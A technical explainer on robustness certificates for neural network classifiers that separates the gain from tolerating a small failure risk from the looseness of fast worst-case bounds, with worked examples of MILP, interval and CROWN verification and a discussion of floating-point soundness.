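# Worst-case and probabilistic robustness certificates: how much safe radius does a small tolerated risk buy?

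## The claim that worst-case certificates are too conservative

A robustness certificate is a guarantee about a classifier, here a neural network that sorts inputs into classes. For a particular input, such as a scan of a handwritten digit, it gives a distance within which no changes to the input, or almost none, will alter the class the network picks. Interest in these guarantees grew after researchers reported in 2013 that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make an otherwise accurate network misread it. Such altered images are called adversarial examples. A network that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one, so testing can't replace a certificate, which also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

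A worst-case certificate allows no failures within its distance, while a probabilistic certificate allows a small, stated share of failures and usually covers a larger distance. Published estimates of how much larger vary widely. For a digit-reading network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reported a distance 76% larger than the worst-case one when at most 0.01% of random perturbations were allowed to cause failure. For the same design, *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) reported a distance 19 times the worst-case one at a tolerated failure rate of 0.1%. Both papers concluded that worst-case analysis can be too conservative when the noise is random. Judging that conclusion requires knowing what each distance measures and how each paper calculated its ratio.

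### Margin and perturbation ball

A digit classifier takes an image and returns ten scores, one for each digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. Most of the experiments use MNIST, a collection of greyscale scans of 28 by 28 pixels, or CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Write f_i(x) for the score of class i on image x. If c is the correct class and t is a rival, the margin against t is

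g_t(x) = f_c(x) − f_t(x).

The classification holds as long as the smallest margin over any rival class, m(x), is positive. For example, if a network gives a scanned 3 a score of 6.1 for "3", 4.8 for "8" and less for every other digit, then m(x) = 6.1 − 4.8 = 1.3, and the network classifies the digit correctly.

The perturbation ball of radius ε around the original image x₀ contains every image within distance ε of x₀. Most of these experiments measure distance in the l-infinity norm, so the ball contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the ball of radius 0.1 contains every image made by independently lightening or darkening each pixel of the scan by up to a tenth of the full range.

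### Three radii

The exact worst-case radius is the distance from x₀ to the nearest misclassified input:

E = min { ‖x − x₀‖ : m(x) ≤ 0 }.

Suppose that some pattern of changes, none larger than 0.06, makes the network read the scanned 3 as an 8, and that no pattern of smaller changes causes any error. Then E is 0.06. Researchers often call E the minimum adversarial distortion. Finding it is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so exact solvers scale poorly to larger networks.

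Faster methods settle for less. They replace the margin with a simpler function m_L that never lies above it anywhere in the ball, and they look for the largest ball on which the simpler function stays positive:

C = max { ε : m_L(x) > 0 for every x in the ball of radius ε }.

This C is the certified radius. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the approximation in such methods may include neuron values that no real input would produce, but must never leave out a value that a real input would produce. C can therefore be smaller than E but never larger. For the scanned 3, a fast method might give a certified radius of 0.03.

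Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, call a radius sound if no failure lies within it, and complete if every larger ball contains one. For a two-class classifier with a linear score w·x + b, the Euclidean radius |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ is both sound and complete. For neural networks, the fast methods are sound but not complete. The proofs of soundness assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. By exploiting rounding errors, Jin and colleagues found misclassified inputs inside certified radii, with a success rate of up to 15% on an MNIST network when they also measured the size of the perturbation in rounded arithmetic.

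The third radius needs a probability distribution as well as a ball. Draw a perturbed image X at random from the ball, uniformly unless someone specifies otherwise, and let p(ε) be the probability that the network misclassifies it. The risk-tolerant radius for a residual risk η is the largest radius up to which that probability stays at or below η:

T(η) = max { ε : p(s) ≤ η for every s ≤ ε }.

If random shifts of up to 0.2 per pixel make the network misread the scanned 3 once in a thousand draws, and larger shifts do so more often, then T(0.001) is 0.2. Anderson and Sojoudi use ε for the residual risk, but Weng and colleagues use it for the radius.

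A single curve, the failure probability plotted against the radius, gives both E and T. It rises from zero at E, the exact worst-case radius, and passes η at T, the risk-tolerant radius. Zhang (2022), in *PRoA*, treats the worst case as the special case in which the tolerated probability is 0%. Control engineers, who ask similar questions about machines with uncertain parameters, used this curve earlier. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (2007) recommends drawing it over a wide range of radii, because a result at one radius gives little information about larger ones. For example, two networks with the same T(0.001) can fail at very different rates when the noise is slightly larger.

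### Three probabilities that all look like "99%"

Coverage is the share of perturbations around one image for which a guarantee holds, or one minus the residual risk. Confidence is the probability, over the random samples used to compute a certificate, that the certificate is correct. Both differ from the share of test images certified, which is measured across the test set.

Anderson and Sojoudi separate the permitted failure rate from the confidence in the certificate. In the strictest setting of their experiments, a certificate gives 99.999% confidence that at least 99.9% of the perturbations in the ball are harmless. This means that at most one in a thousand perturbations, drawn uniformly, makes the network prefer a rival class, which they picked at random for each image. The confidence is below 100% because they tested a finite number of random perturbations, which can miss failures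 by luck. For example, if exactly 0.1% of perturbations fail, 1,000 draws will still include no failures about 37% of the time. Drawing more samples raises the confidence but doesn't change the permitted failure rate.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports an exact analysis of an MNIST classifier at radius 0.1. The solver found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the other 95.62%. Each proof covers every perturbation within the radius, without sampling. The 95.62% is a share of images, which *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines as robustness over a dataset, the number of certified inputs divided by the total number of inputs.

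Papers do mix up coverage and confidence. Weng and colleagues report "99.99% confidence", but their figure is coverage, since they calculate a bound on the failure probability without sampling. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, list that coverage figure as "≥ 99%" in a row labelled "confidence". The same row gives the confidence of randomized smoothing, which certifies a noise-averaged version of the classifier, and of their own method, which relies on sampled ranges of neuron values. Another of their tables shows "≥ 99%" beside 98.61%, which is the share of test cases the method certified (71 of 72).

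### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the case against worst-case certificates runs as follows.

1. A single failing point caps the worst-case radius.
2. Failing points can be extremely rare within a larger ball.
3. Some uses can tolerate a known, small failure rate.
4. Therefore the worst-case radius understates the region in which the network is usable.

By the definition of E, a single failing point caps the exact radius, so this needs no experimental support. Marzari and colleagues note that one bad input, even a one-pixel change, invalidates the entire region, however harmless the rest of it is. But a certified radius may stop far short of any failing point because the approximation used to compute it became too crude, not because of a rare failure.

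The claim that failures are rare has to be tested for a particular network, ball and distribution. This requires showing that the ball contains a failure and measuring how often random draws hit one. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) does both for a small network that judges whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had specified 500 safety properties for the network, and exact verification had shown that 172 of them can be violated. Webb and colleagues drew ten billion random inputs for each property and found no violation for 8 of the 172. A second method, which moves its samples step by step towards failure, found violations for all 172. Failures can therefore be so rare that ten billion random draws miss them, and plain sampling cannot distinguish such failures from none. However, the network has only six inputs,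 and the result does not show how rare failures are in image classifiers.

Whether an application can tolerate a known failure rate depends on where the perturbations come from, how many inputs it receives and how much harm each error does. Webb and colleagues argue that most practical applications have some acceptable level of risk. In their example, object recognition in a self-driving car, perfect robustness is almost certainly unattainable, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy. Weng and colleagues list data rounding, preprocessing and background noise as sources of random perturbation. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) makes the stronger claim that random uncertainty often models reality more accurately than worst-case uncertainty does. These arguments are plausible, but I find no measurements of real noise supporting them.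 A residual risk of 0.001 allows about a thousand expected errors per million inputs with noise of that size, which may be acceptable for sorting mail but not for driving.

The premise does not hold for some threats. Webb and colleagues concede that against an effective adversary the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) starts from that position and assumes that every test input arrives in its worst perturbed form.

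The conclusion also requires the noise in the measurement to match the noise that occurs in deployment. A low failure rate under uniform pixel noise is not evidence of a low failure rate in fog or with a tilted camera. Worst-case analysis has a similar weakness, as control engineers pointed out long ago. Someone has to choose the size of the ball, and real disturbances may fall outside it. *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (2007) likewise argues that accepting a small risk can considerably enlarge the permissible uncertainty, and adds that a worst-case design also carries risk.

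### A gain over which worst case?

Even if all the premises hold, the size of a reported gain may have little to do with them. Most papers divide a risk-tolerant radius by a certified radius, and that ratio has two factors:

T/C = (T/E) × (E/C).

T/E is the gain from tolerance, the part that the argument is about. E/C expresses the relaxation gap as a ratio, and it measures only how loose the worst-case method was. For the scanned 3, with C = 0.03, E = 0.06 and T = 0.2, a paper would report a gain of 6.7. A factor of 2 comes from loose bounding, which a better solver could remove without tolerating any failure, and a factor of 3.3 comes from tolerance. (Published values of T are usually lower bounds too, so the true gain from tolerance can be larger than a paper's figures suggest.)

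Loose bounds alone can account for factors of this size. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that its Fast-Lin method certifies radii 2 to 3 times smaller than the exact ones on small networks. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), using ten images per dataset, reports that attacks succeeded at 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and at 1.5 to 2 times for CIFAR-10. An attack may miss the nearest failure, so these ratios can overstate the gap between certified and exact radii.

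This looseness casts doubt on the smaller published gains. On an MNIST network with two layers of 20 neurons, Weng and colleagues raised Fast-Lin's certified radius from 0.0272 to 0.0439, a factor of 1.6, by tolerating a 0.01% risk. If Fast-Lin also understates the exact worst-case radius by a factor of 2 to 3 on this network, the exact radius is between about 0.054 and 0.082. The ball of radius 0.0439 would then contain no failures, and an exact solver could certify it without tolerating any risk.

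The largest gains are harder to attribute to loose worst-case bounds alone. On a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, Anderson and Sojoudi's radius is 0.569 against a worst-case value of 0.0096, a ratio of 59. The smaller number is a certified lower bound from CROWN, another fast method, and Weng and colleagues list the identical value as such. Anderson and Sojoudi describe it as the minimum adversarial distortion, which would make the whole ratio a gain from tolerance. If the exact radius were 2 to 5 times the certified bound, tolerance would still account for a gain of roughly 12 to 30 times. But linear bounds of this kind may well loosen as networks grow, as Weng and colleagues conjectured, and the gap on this network could be far wider than 5. Separating the gain from tolerance from the looseness of the bound would require the exact radius, or at least an upper bound on it from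 a strong attack.

Changing the worst-case verifier used as the baseline gives a partial check, because a better verifier lowers T/C but leaves T/E unchanged. Marzari and colleagues compared their method with CROWN and three newer worst-case verifiers on one MNIST network. Their certified radius was at least 1.5 times as large as each verifier's, but they report that this advantage shrank as the worst-case bounds tightened.

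## Exact verification of small networks

Separating the two causes of a reported gain requires the exact worst-case radius E, which exact verifiers can compute for small networks. Given a perturbation ball and enough time, an exact verifier either proves that the ball contains no misclassified input or finds one. (The literature also calls these verifiers complete.)

Most exact verifiers rely on the fact that a ReLU neuron is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, returning zero. Once the verifier fixes the state of every neuron, the network reduces to a linear function, and finding its lowest margin is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. But k neurons can have up to 2^k combinations of states. Checking them one at a time is impractical for all but the smallest networks, so an exact verifier has to rule out many combinations at once.

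### Writing the network as constraints

Suppose a neuron receives the value z and returns y = max(0, z), and suppose z stays between l and u for every image in the ball. Fast methods such as interval arithmetic supply these limits. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always active and y = z. If u is at most 0, the neuron is always inactive and y = 0. Only a neuron with l < 0 < u can switch states within the ball, and researchers call such a neuron unstable. For each unstable neuron, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

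y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z to be at least 0. So the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly, and a indicates whether the neuron is active.

The rest of the network is already linear. Each z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and the ball only limits each pixel to within ε of its original value. The verifier uses a solver to find the lowest margin against each rival class. If that margin is positive for every rival, the ball contains no failure. Otherwise, the solver returns an input with a margin of 0 or less as a counterexample. A problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables is called a mixed-integer linear program.

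### Branch and bound

The solver begins by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. For a single neuron, the relaxed constraints allow any y from max(0, z) up to the line u(z − l)/(u − l). If l = −2 and u = 2, a neuron with z = 0 should return 0, but the relaxed constraints allow anything up to 1. The lowest margin in the relaxed problem can therefore be too low but never too high. If this margin is positive, the ball is safe. Otherwise the solver picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into the cases a = 0 and a = 1, and computes a new bound for each.

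A small example shows how this works. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which start at 0 and may each move by up to 1 in either direction, and let

y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), margin = 2.5 − y₁ − y₂.

Both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2. The lowest margin in the relaxed problem is −0.5, which occurs, for instance, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. There the relaxation allows each neuron an output of 1.5, although the true output is 1. The solver can't certify the ball yet, so it splits on the first neuron.

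- If the first neuron is inactive, y₁ is 0 and y₂ is at most 2. The margin is at least 0.5, so this case is safe.
- If the first neuron is active, the relaxed bound is still −0.5, and the solver splits on the second neuron. With the second neuron inactive, the margin is 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂), which is at least 0.5. With it active, the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, which is also at least 0.5.

Every case is safe, so the ball is safe. The solver settled the first case without splitting on the second neuron, and in a larger network one such step can eliminate very many combinations. The search must end because each split fixes one neuron and the network has finitely many. Once the solver has fixed every unstable neuron, the linear program is exact.

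Reluplex, published by Guy Katz and colleagues in 2017, also splits the problem according to whether a neuron is active. It represents the network as linear constraints with special rules for the ReLUs, and splits on a neuron only when necessary.

### From one ball to a radius

A ball contains every smaller ball around the same image, so a proof at one radius covers all smaller radii. A verifier can therefore find E by bisection. It starts with one radius known to be safe and a larger one known to include a failure, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half of the interval in which the result changes. Narrowing an interval from 0.5 to 0.001 takes nine tests. A mixed-integer solver can also find E without bisection, by minimising the distance to a misclassified input.

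In the two-neuron example, the relaxed problem certifies a radius of only 0.83 without branching. With branching, the verifier certifies the exact radius of 1.25, which is 1.5 times larger. If a test runs out of time, the verifier can still report that the exact radius lies between the largest radius it proved safe and the distance to the nearest failure it found.

Successive tests repeat much of the same work. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, reduce this repetition by recording combinations of neuron states that the verifier has ruled out. If no failure in a ball of radius 0.1 has a particular combination of states, no failure in a smaller ball around the same input has it either, so the verifier can skip that combination when it tests smaller radii. It can't do the same for larger radii, because a larger ball contains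 new inputs.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Whether a ball contains a failure is such a question, because running the network once on a failing input confirms that it fails. A question in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for answering it would provide a fast method for every other question in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

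To prove that a problem is this hard, researchers show that it can represent another problem already known to be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* uses set cover, which asks how few sets from a given collection are enough to include every one of n elements. The simplest version of the construction has one input u_j for each set, equal to 1 if the set is chosen and 0 if not. For each element i, the network computes

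v_i = 1 − max(0, 1 − the sum of u_j over the sets containing i).

Each v_i is 1 if at least one chosen set contains element i, and 0 otherwise. The output, max(0, v₁ + … + v_n − n + 1), is positive only if the chosen sets cover every element.

At the starting point every input is 0, so no set is chosen, and a positive output counts as a failure. The nearest failure switches on the fewest inputs, and that number is the size of the smallest cover. With elements 1, 2 and 3 and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3}, no single set covers all the elements but two sets can, so the nearest failure is at distance 2. A verifier that could quickly find the nearest failure in any ReLU network could therefore quickly solve any set-cover problem. A fuller proof extends the construction to real-valued inputs.

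The same construction shows that even approximating the radius is hard. Unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, no fast method can guarantee a radius within a factor of about ln n of the exact one for every network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9. The theorem measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs (the l1 norm), so it doesn't directly cover the l-infinity balls used in most of the experiments. Still, it suggests that poorly designed methods are not the only reason for wide relaxation gaps.

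### Unstable neurons and running time

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and particular networks can be far easier to verify. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, verification time depended more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. Two of the MNIST networks tested at radius 0.1 had the same design and 4,804 neurons each. The one trained to keep a provable bound on its worst-case loss low had about 121 unstable neurons per image, and verification took 3.5 seconds on average. The one trained on adversarial examples had about 546, and verification took 136 seconds.

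A network with only 500 neurons took 312 seconds, longer than either. About 298 of its neurons were unstable, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on 16% of the images. When the researchers set most of the network's smallest weights to zero, timeouts fell to 3%, while the error rate on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

Tight limits on each neuron also speed up verification. Replacing l and u with a single symmetric limit, −M and M, raised the average time for the first network from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds. Loose limits make the relaxed problem less informative, so the solver has to split more often.

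The largest network in the paper has 107,496 neurons and classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. Despite the network's size, the solver timed out on only 0.31% of test images, because training again kept a provable bound on the worst-case loss low and left few unstable neurons. The network also misclassifies 73% of unaltered test images. Its low timeout rate is weak evidence that the solver could handle a network trained only for accuracy, even a much smaller one.

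### What "exact" means for tanh

A tanh neuron maps its input smoothly to a value between −1 and 1. Its curve has no straight pieces, so no finite set of linear constraints and binary variables can represent it exactly. A verifier can only bound the curve between simpler functions and tighten those bounds.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, divide the range of z into cells and replace the curve in each cell with its lowest and highest values there. Between z = 0 and z = 0.5, for example, tanh rises from 0 to 0.462, so the gap between these values is 0.462. Cutting the cell in half reduces the gap to 0.245 in one half and 0.217 in the other. Each further cut roughly halves the gap again, but no finite number of cuts removes it.

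More cells also require more binary variables. A standard encoding uses one variable per cell, so 64 cells need 64 variables for each neuron. Li and colleagues number the cells in binary, which reduces this to six. They designed the method for Ising machines, special-purpose hardware that searches over binary choices and has limited capacity for variables.

Branch and bound has the same limitation on curved activation functions. Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two straight lines, so one split per neuron is enough. The pieces of a tanh are still curved however many times the verifier splits it.

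Whether the search ends depends on the lowest margin in the ball. Li and colleagues show that if this margin is above zero, a fine enough partition will prove the ball safe. If it is below zero, the misclassified inputs fill a small region, and a sufficiently thorough search will find one of them. If it is exactly zero, the bounds can keep approaching zero without the search ever ending.

For a tanh network, "exact" means that a verifier can narrow the interval around E to any chosen width, unless the margin touches zero without crossing it. Bisection on a ReLU network also stops at a chosen width, so the reported radii may look equally precise, but each test is guaranteed to finish only on a ReLU network.

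### Measured radii

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* gives exact radii, computed with Reluplex, for two small MNIST networks. The table compares them with the best certified radius from the paper's fast methods and linear programs, and with the size of the smallest successful attack. An attack finds an actual failure, so the exact radius can't be larger than the attack's size. All figures are l-infinity distances averaged over 100 test images.

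| MNIST network | Best certified radius | Exact radius | Smallest attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 3 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0339 | infeasible | 0.1291 |
| 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0243 | infeasible | 0.1484 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0082 | infeasible | 0.1303 |

These figures are for one rival class per image, picked at random. The nearest failure of any kind may be closer, so E as defined earlier could be smaller.

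On the two small networks, the exact radius is 2.4 and 2.8 times the best certified radius. Mixed-integer solving later ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex on the same task. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* likewise found the best certified radius to be less than half the exact one.

These measurements support the earlier suspicion that *PROVEN*'s enlarged ball, of radius 0.0439 on a network with two layers of 20 neurons, typically contains no failures. The exact radius for a network of this design averages 0.0777. The two papers can't have used identical test cases, since Fast-Lin's certified radius is 0.0309 in the paper that reports the exact radius and 0.0272 in *PROVEN*. Scaling the exact radius down in proportion gives about 0.068, which is still well above 0.0439.

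The attack on the largest network helps separate the causes of the biggest gain, Anderson and Sojoudi's ratio of 59 between the probabilistic radius (0.569) and the worst-case radius (0.0096). That network has the same design as theirs, and the attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.1303. If the two sets of images are comparable, loose bounds account for a factor of at most 14, and tolerating risk accounts for a factor of at least 4.4. This is strong evidence that tolerating rare failures enlarges the radius here, although by how much remains uncertain.

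The uncertainty remains because attacks miss failures. They overestimated the exact radius by 4% on the small two-layer network and by 19% on the three-layer one. The error could be larger on bigger networks, which would make the gain from tolerance larger too. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* found failures for 49% of test images on one MNIST network at radius 0.4, whereas a strong standard attack found them for only 39%.

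Exact radii still take a long time to compute. Elsaleh and colleagues used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, on a network with two layers of 256 neurons, taken from the 2021 benchmarks of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers. They tried to find the radius for 1,000 MNIST images to within 0.001. Marabou finished 160 before the time limit. Reusing what it had ruled out in earlier tests raised that to 185 and cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds.

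More than four-fifths of the images therefore remained unresolved on a network with only 512 hidden neurons. The resolved images may also be unusually easy, so their average radius could misrepresent the whole test set. Other exact verifiers can do better than Marabou, however. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that branch and bound is significantly more efficient when run on graphics processors.

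### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Exact verifiers, like the fast methods, prove their results for real-number arithmetic. Deployed networks almost always use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the answer. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 gives 0 because 2^24 + 1 is rounded to 2^24, while (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 gives 1.

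Using examples of this kind, Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier's bounds can be correct for real-number arithmetic and still exclude the deployed network's output. Using more digits in the proof doesn't help, because the proof would still describe a different function from the deployed one. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order on each run, so a single input can have several possible outputs. They also built networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or order of operations in the deployment environment. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed behaviour correctly.

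An exact radius is especially sensitive to rounding errors because the margin is almost zero near the failure that determines E, so a tiny error can change its sign. A conservative method stops earlier, but that may not leave enough room for rounding errors. Murray (2026) tested this on a formally verified certifier in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The certifier computes a limit L on how fast the margin can change with distance, and certifies a Euclidean radius ε if the margin exceeds L·ε.

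Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested, which classify MNIST digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10 photographs. The radii were tiny, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the networks' standard radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found no failure near any certified test image. The search could have missed failures, but rounding appears to matter very little at these distances for networks trained in the usual way.

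The result changes if an attacker controls the weights, which is a risk when someone else supplies the network. Murray added large constants to the MNIST network that cancel out in real arithmetic but leave rounding errors in floating point. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those images, the search found a misclassified image within the certified distance. The same change produced 204 false certificates on the clothing images and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of all certificates.

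Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably fix rounding errors. Jin and colleagues show that the size of the error depends on the number of inputs and operations, and that attacks can still succeed within a radius reduced by 0.1. Murray instead calculates how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the ball, and requires the margin to be large enough to cover that as well. Few certificates were lost except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of them. The theory doesn't yet cover tanh, because computing it in floating point introduces its own rounding errors.

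An exact proof therefore establishes zero residual risk only for the real-number network. Extending the proof to the deployed network requires a bound on rounding errors, which depends on the number format and how the hardware does the calculation. Rounding is a minor concern for the published gains, because the false certificates on unaltered networks appeared at radii of a few millionths or less, while successful attacks on MNIST have radii up to 16 times the certified ones.

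## Fast worst-case bounds and a network small enough to work by hand

Exact verifiers can find the radius E only for small networks, so most published gains start from a certified radius C that a faster method computed. A fast method computes one conservative estimate of the lowest margin in the ball, without searching through the states of the neurons, and certifies the ball if that estimate is above zero.

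A network with two inputs is small enough to show every step. Marzari and colleagues use this one to illustrate their own method:

p = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂), q = max(0, −3x₁ + 4x₂)

r = max(0, 4p − 2q), s = max(0, 2p + q)

margin = s − 2r

At the input (0, 1), p = 1, q = 4, r = 0 and s = 6, so the margin is 6. The changes to the two inputs, d₁ and d₂, each lie between −ε and ε. Marzari and colleagues analyse only the ball of radius 2, which contains failures. The calculations below for smaller balls are not from their paper, but readers can check them by hand.

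### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation carries a range of possible values through the network, one layer at a time. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. For the highest value, it does the opposite. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with zero.

At radius 0.25, the inputs lie between −0.25 and 0.25 and between 0.75 and 1.25. The ranges are then:

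- p lies between 0.25 and 1.75, and q between 2.25 and 5.75.
- 4p − 2q lies between −10.5 and 2.5, so r is at most 2.5.
- s lies between 2.75 and 9.25.
- The margin is at least 2.75 − 2 × 2.5 = −2.25.

The estimate is negative, so interval bounds don't certify this ball, even though the true lowest margin in it is 3.75. The estimate is too low because interval bounds don't track which inputs produce each value. The highest value of r is calculated with p at 1.75 and the lowest value of s with p at 0.25, but no single input gives both values of p. Even on its own, the value 2.5 for r is impossible, because p is highest when x₂ rises and q is lowest when x₂ falls.

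Such conflicts can arise at every layer, so the ranges tend to widen quickly in deep networks. But the calculation is fast, taking little more computation than running the network twice.

### Lines in place of neurons

A linear relaxation preserves the dependence on the inputs. It encloses each unstable neuron between two straight lines, which gives a lower bound on the margin that is a linear function of the inputs.

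For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which has slope u/(u − l). A mixed-integer solver uses the same upper line before it splits any neuron. The lower line is αz, which stays below the ReLU for any slope α from 0 to 1.

Methods differ mainly in how they choose α. Fast-Lin, the method from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, makes the two lines parallel by setting α to u/(u − l). *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which sets α to 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. For a neuron whose input ranges from −1 to 3, the area is 1.5 under Fast-Lin and 0.5 under CROWN. But minimizing the area at one neuron doesn't guarantee the best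 bound on the margin, so a later method, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes to improve the final bound.

Lines can also enclose a tanh neuron. Where z is positive, the tanh curve bends downwards, so a straight line between its two ends lies below it and any tangent lies above it. Where z is negative, the curve bends upwards, so the tangent lies below and the line between the ends lies above. If the range includes both signs, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at a point further right, while the lower line starts at the right end and touches it further left. For a range from −1 to 1, the upper line touches the curve at about z = 0.46, which can be found with a short numerical search.

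### Substituting backwards

CROWN starts with the margin and works back to the inputs one layer at a time. To get a lower bound on the margin, it replaces each neuron with its lower line if the neuron's coefficient in the current expression is positive, and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative.

In the small network at radius 0.25, r is the only unstable neuron. Its coefficient in the margin is −2, so CROWN uses the upper line. With the interval range from −10.5 to 2.5, the slope is 2.5/13, or about 0.192, and

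margin ≥ s − 2 × 0.192 × (4p − 2q + 10.5).

Since s equals 2p + q throughout this ball, the right-hand side is about 0.46p + 1.77q − 4.04. Both p and q stay active, so they are linear in the inputs too: p = 1 + 2d₁ + d₂ and q = 4 − 3d₁ + 4d₂. Substituting them gives

margin ≥ 3.50 − 4.38d₁ + 7.54d₂.

This expression is lowest when each change moves as far as it can in the harmful direction, here d₁ = 0.25 and d₂ = −0.25. Its value is then 3.50 − 0.25 × (4.38 + 7.54) = 0.52, which is positive, so CROWN certifies a ball that interval bounds could not.

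The same formula works for any number of inputs. If the linear lower bound is A·x + k, its minimum over an l-infinity ball is

A·x₀ + k − ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …).

For a Euclidean ball, the ordinary length of A replaces the sum of absolute values. The method is fast largely because it needs no optimisation software.

CROWN can improve the result further by applying backward substitution to the hidden neurons as well. Written in terms of the inputs, the value entering r is −4 + 14d₁ − 4d₂, which lies between −8.5 and 0.5, a much narrower range than the interval method gave. This range raises the bound on the margin from 0.52 to 3.75, which is the true minimum. The bound is exact because the upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range, and the lowest margin in this network occurs where the value entering r is highest.

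Fast-Lin and CROWN compute their neuron ranges this way, layer by layer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the amount of computation for m layers of n neurons grows as m²n³. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN took 3.6 seconds per image on one processor core.

The method finds its radius by bisection, as an exact verifier can, and has to recompute every range and line for each new ε.

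### Three radii for the small network

The worked network is simple enough to give formulas for all three radii defined at the start: certified, exact and risk-tolerant.

**Interval bounds.** As long as ε is below 1/3, p and q stay active. Once ε passes 2/13, r may become active too, and the interval estimate of the lowest margin is

(6 − 13ε) − 2(26ε − 4) = 14 − 65ε.

It reaches zero at 14/65, so the certified radius is 0.215.

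The exact radius is 14/41, or about 0.341. When p, q and r are all active, the margin is 14 − 27d₁ + 14d₂. Its lowest value in a ball of radius ε is 14 − 41ε, at the corner where x₁ has risen by ε and x₂ has fallen by ε. This reaches zero at ε = 14/41, where s is 176/41 and r is 88/41, so the margin s − 2r is zero. When r is inactive, the margin equals s, which stays positive throughout balls of this size, so no other part of the ball can contain a nearer failure.

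**The risk-tolerant radius.** In a slightly larger ball, the failures fill a small right-angled triangle in the same corner. Its two shorter sides have lengths (41ε − 14)/27 and (41ε − 14)/14, so its area is (41ε − 14)²/756. The whole ball is a square of area 4ε². A uniformly random perturbation therefore fails with probability

p(ε) = (41ε − 14)²/(3024ε²).

Setting this to 1% gives a radius of 0.394.

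A paper that compared 0.394 with the interval radius would report a gain of 1.83. The gain splits as follows:

T/C = (E/C) × (T/E) = 1.585 × 1.155 = 1.83.

The relaxation gap contributes a factor of 1.59 and tolerating failures contributes a factor of 1.155, so most of the apparent benefit of accepting a 1% risk comes from comparing the result with a loose bound.

A better worst-case method removes nearly all of the relaxation gap without changing the network or the tolerated risk:

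| Worst-case method | Worst-case radius | Gain from a 1% risk over this radius |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.215 | 1.83 |
| CROWN with interval ranges for the neurons | 0.261 | 1.51 |
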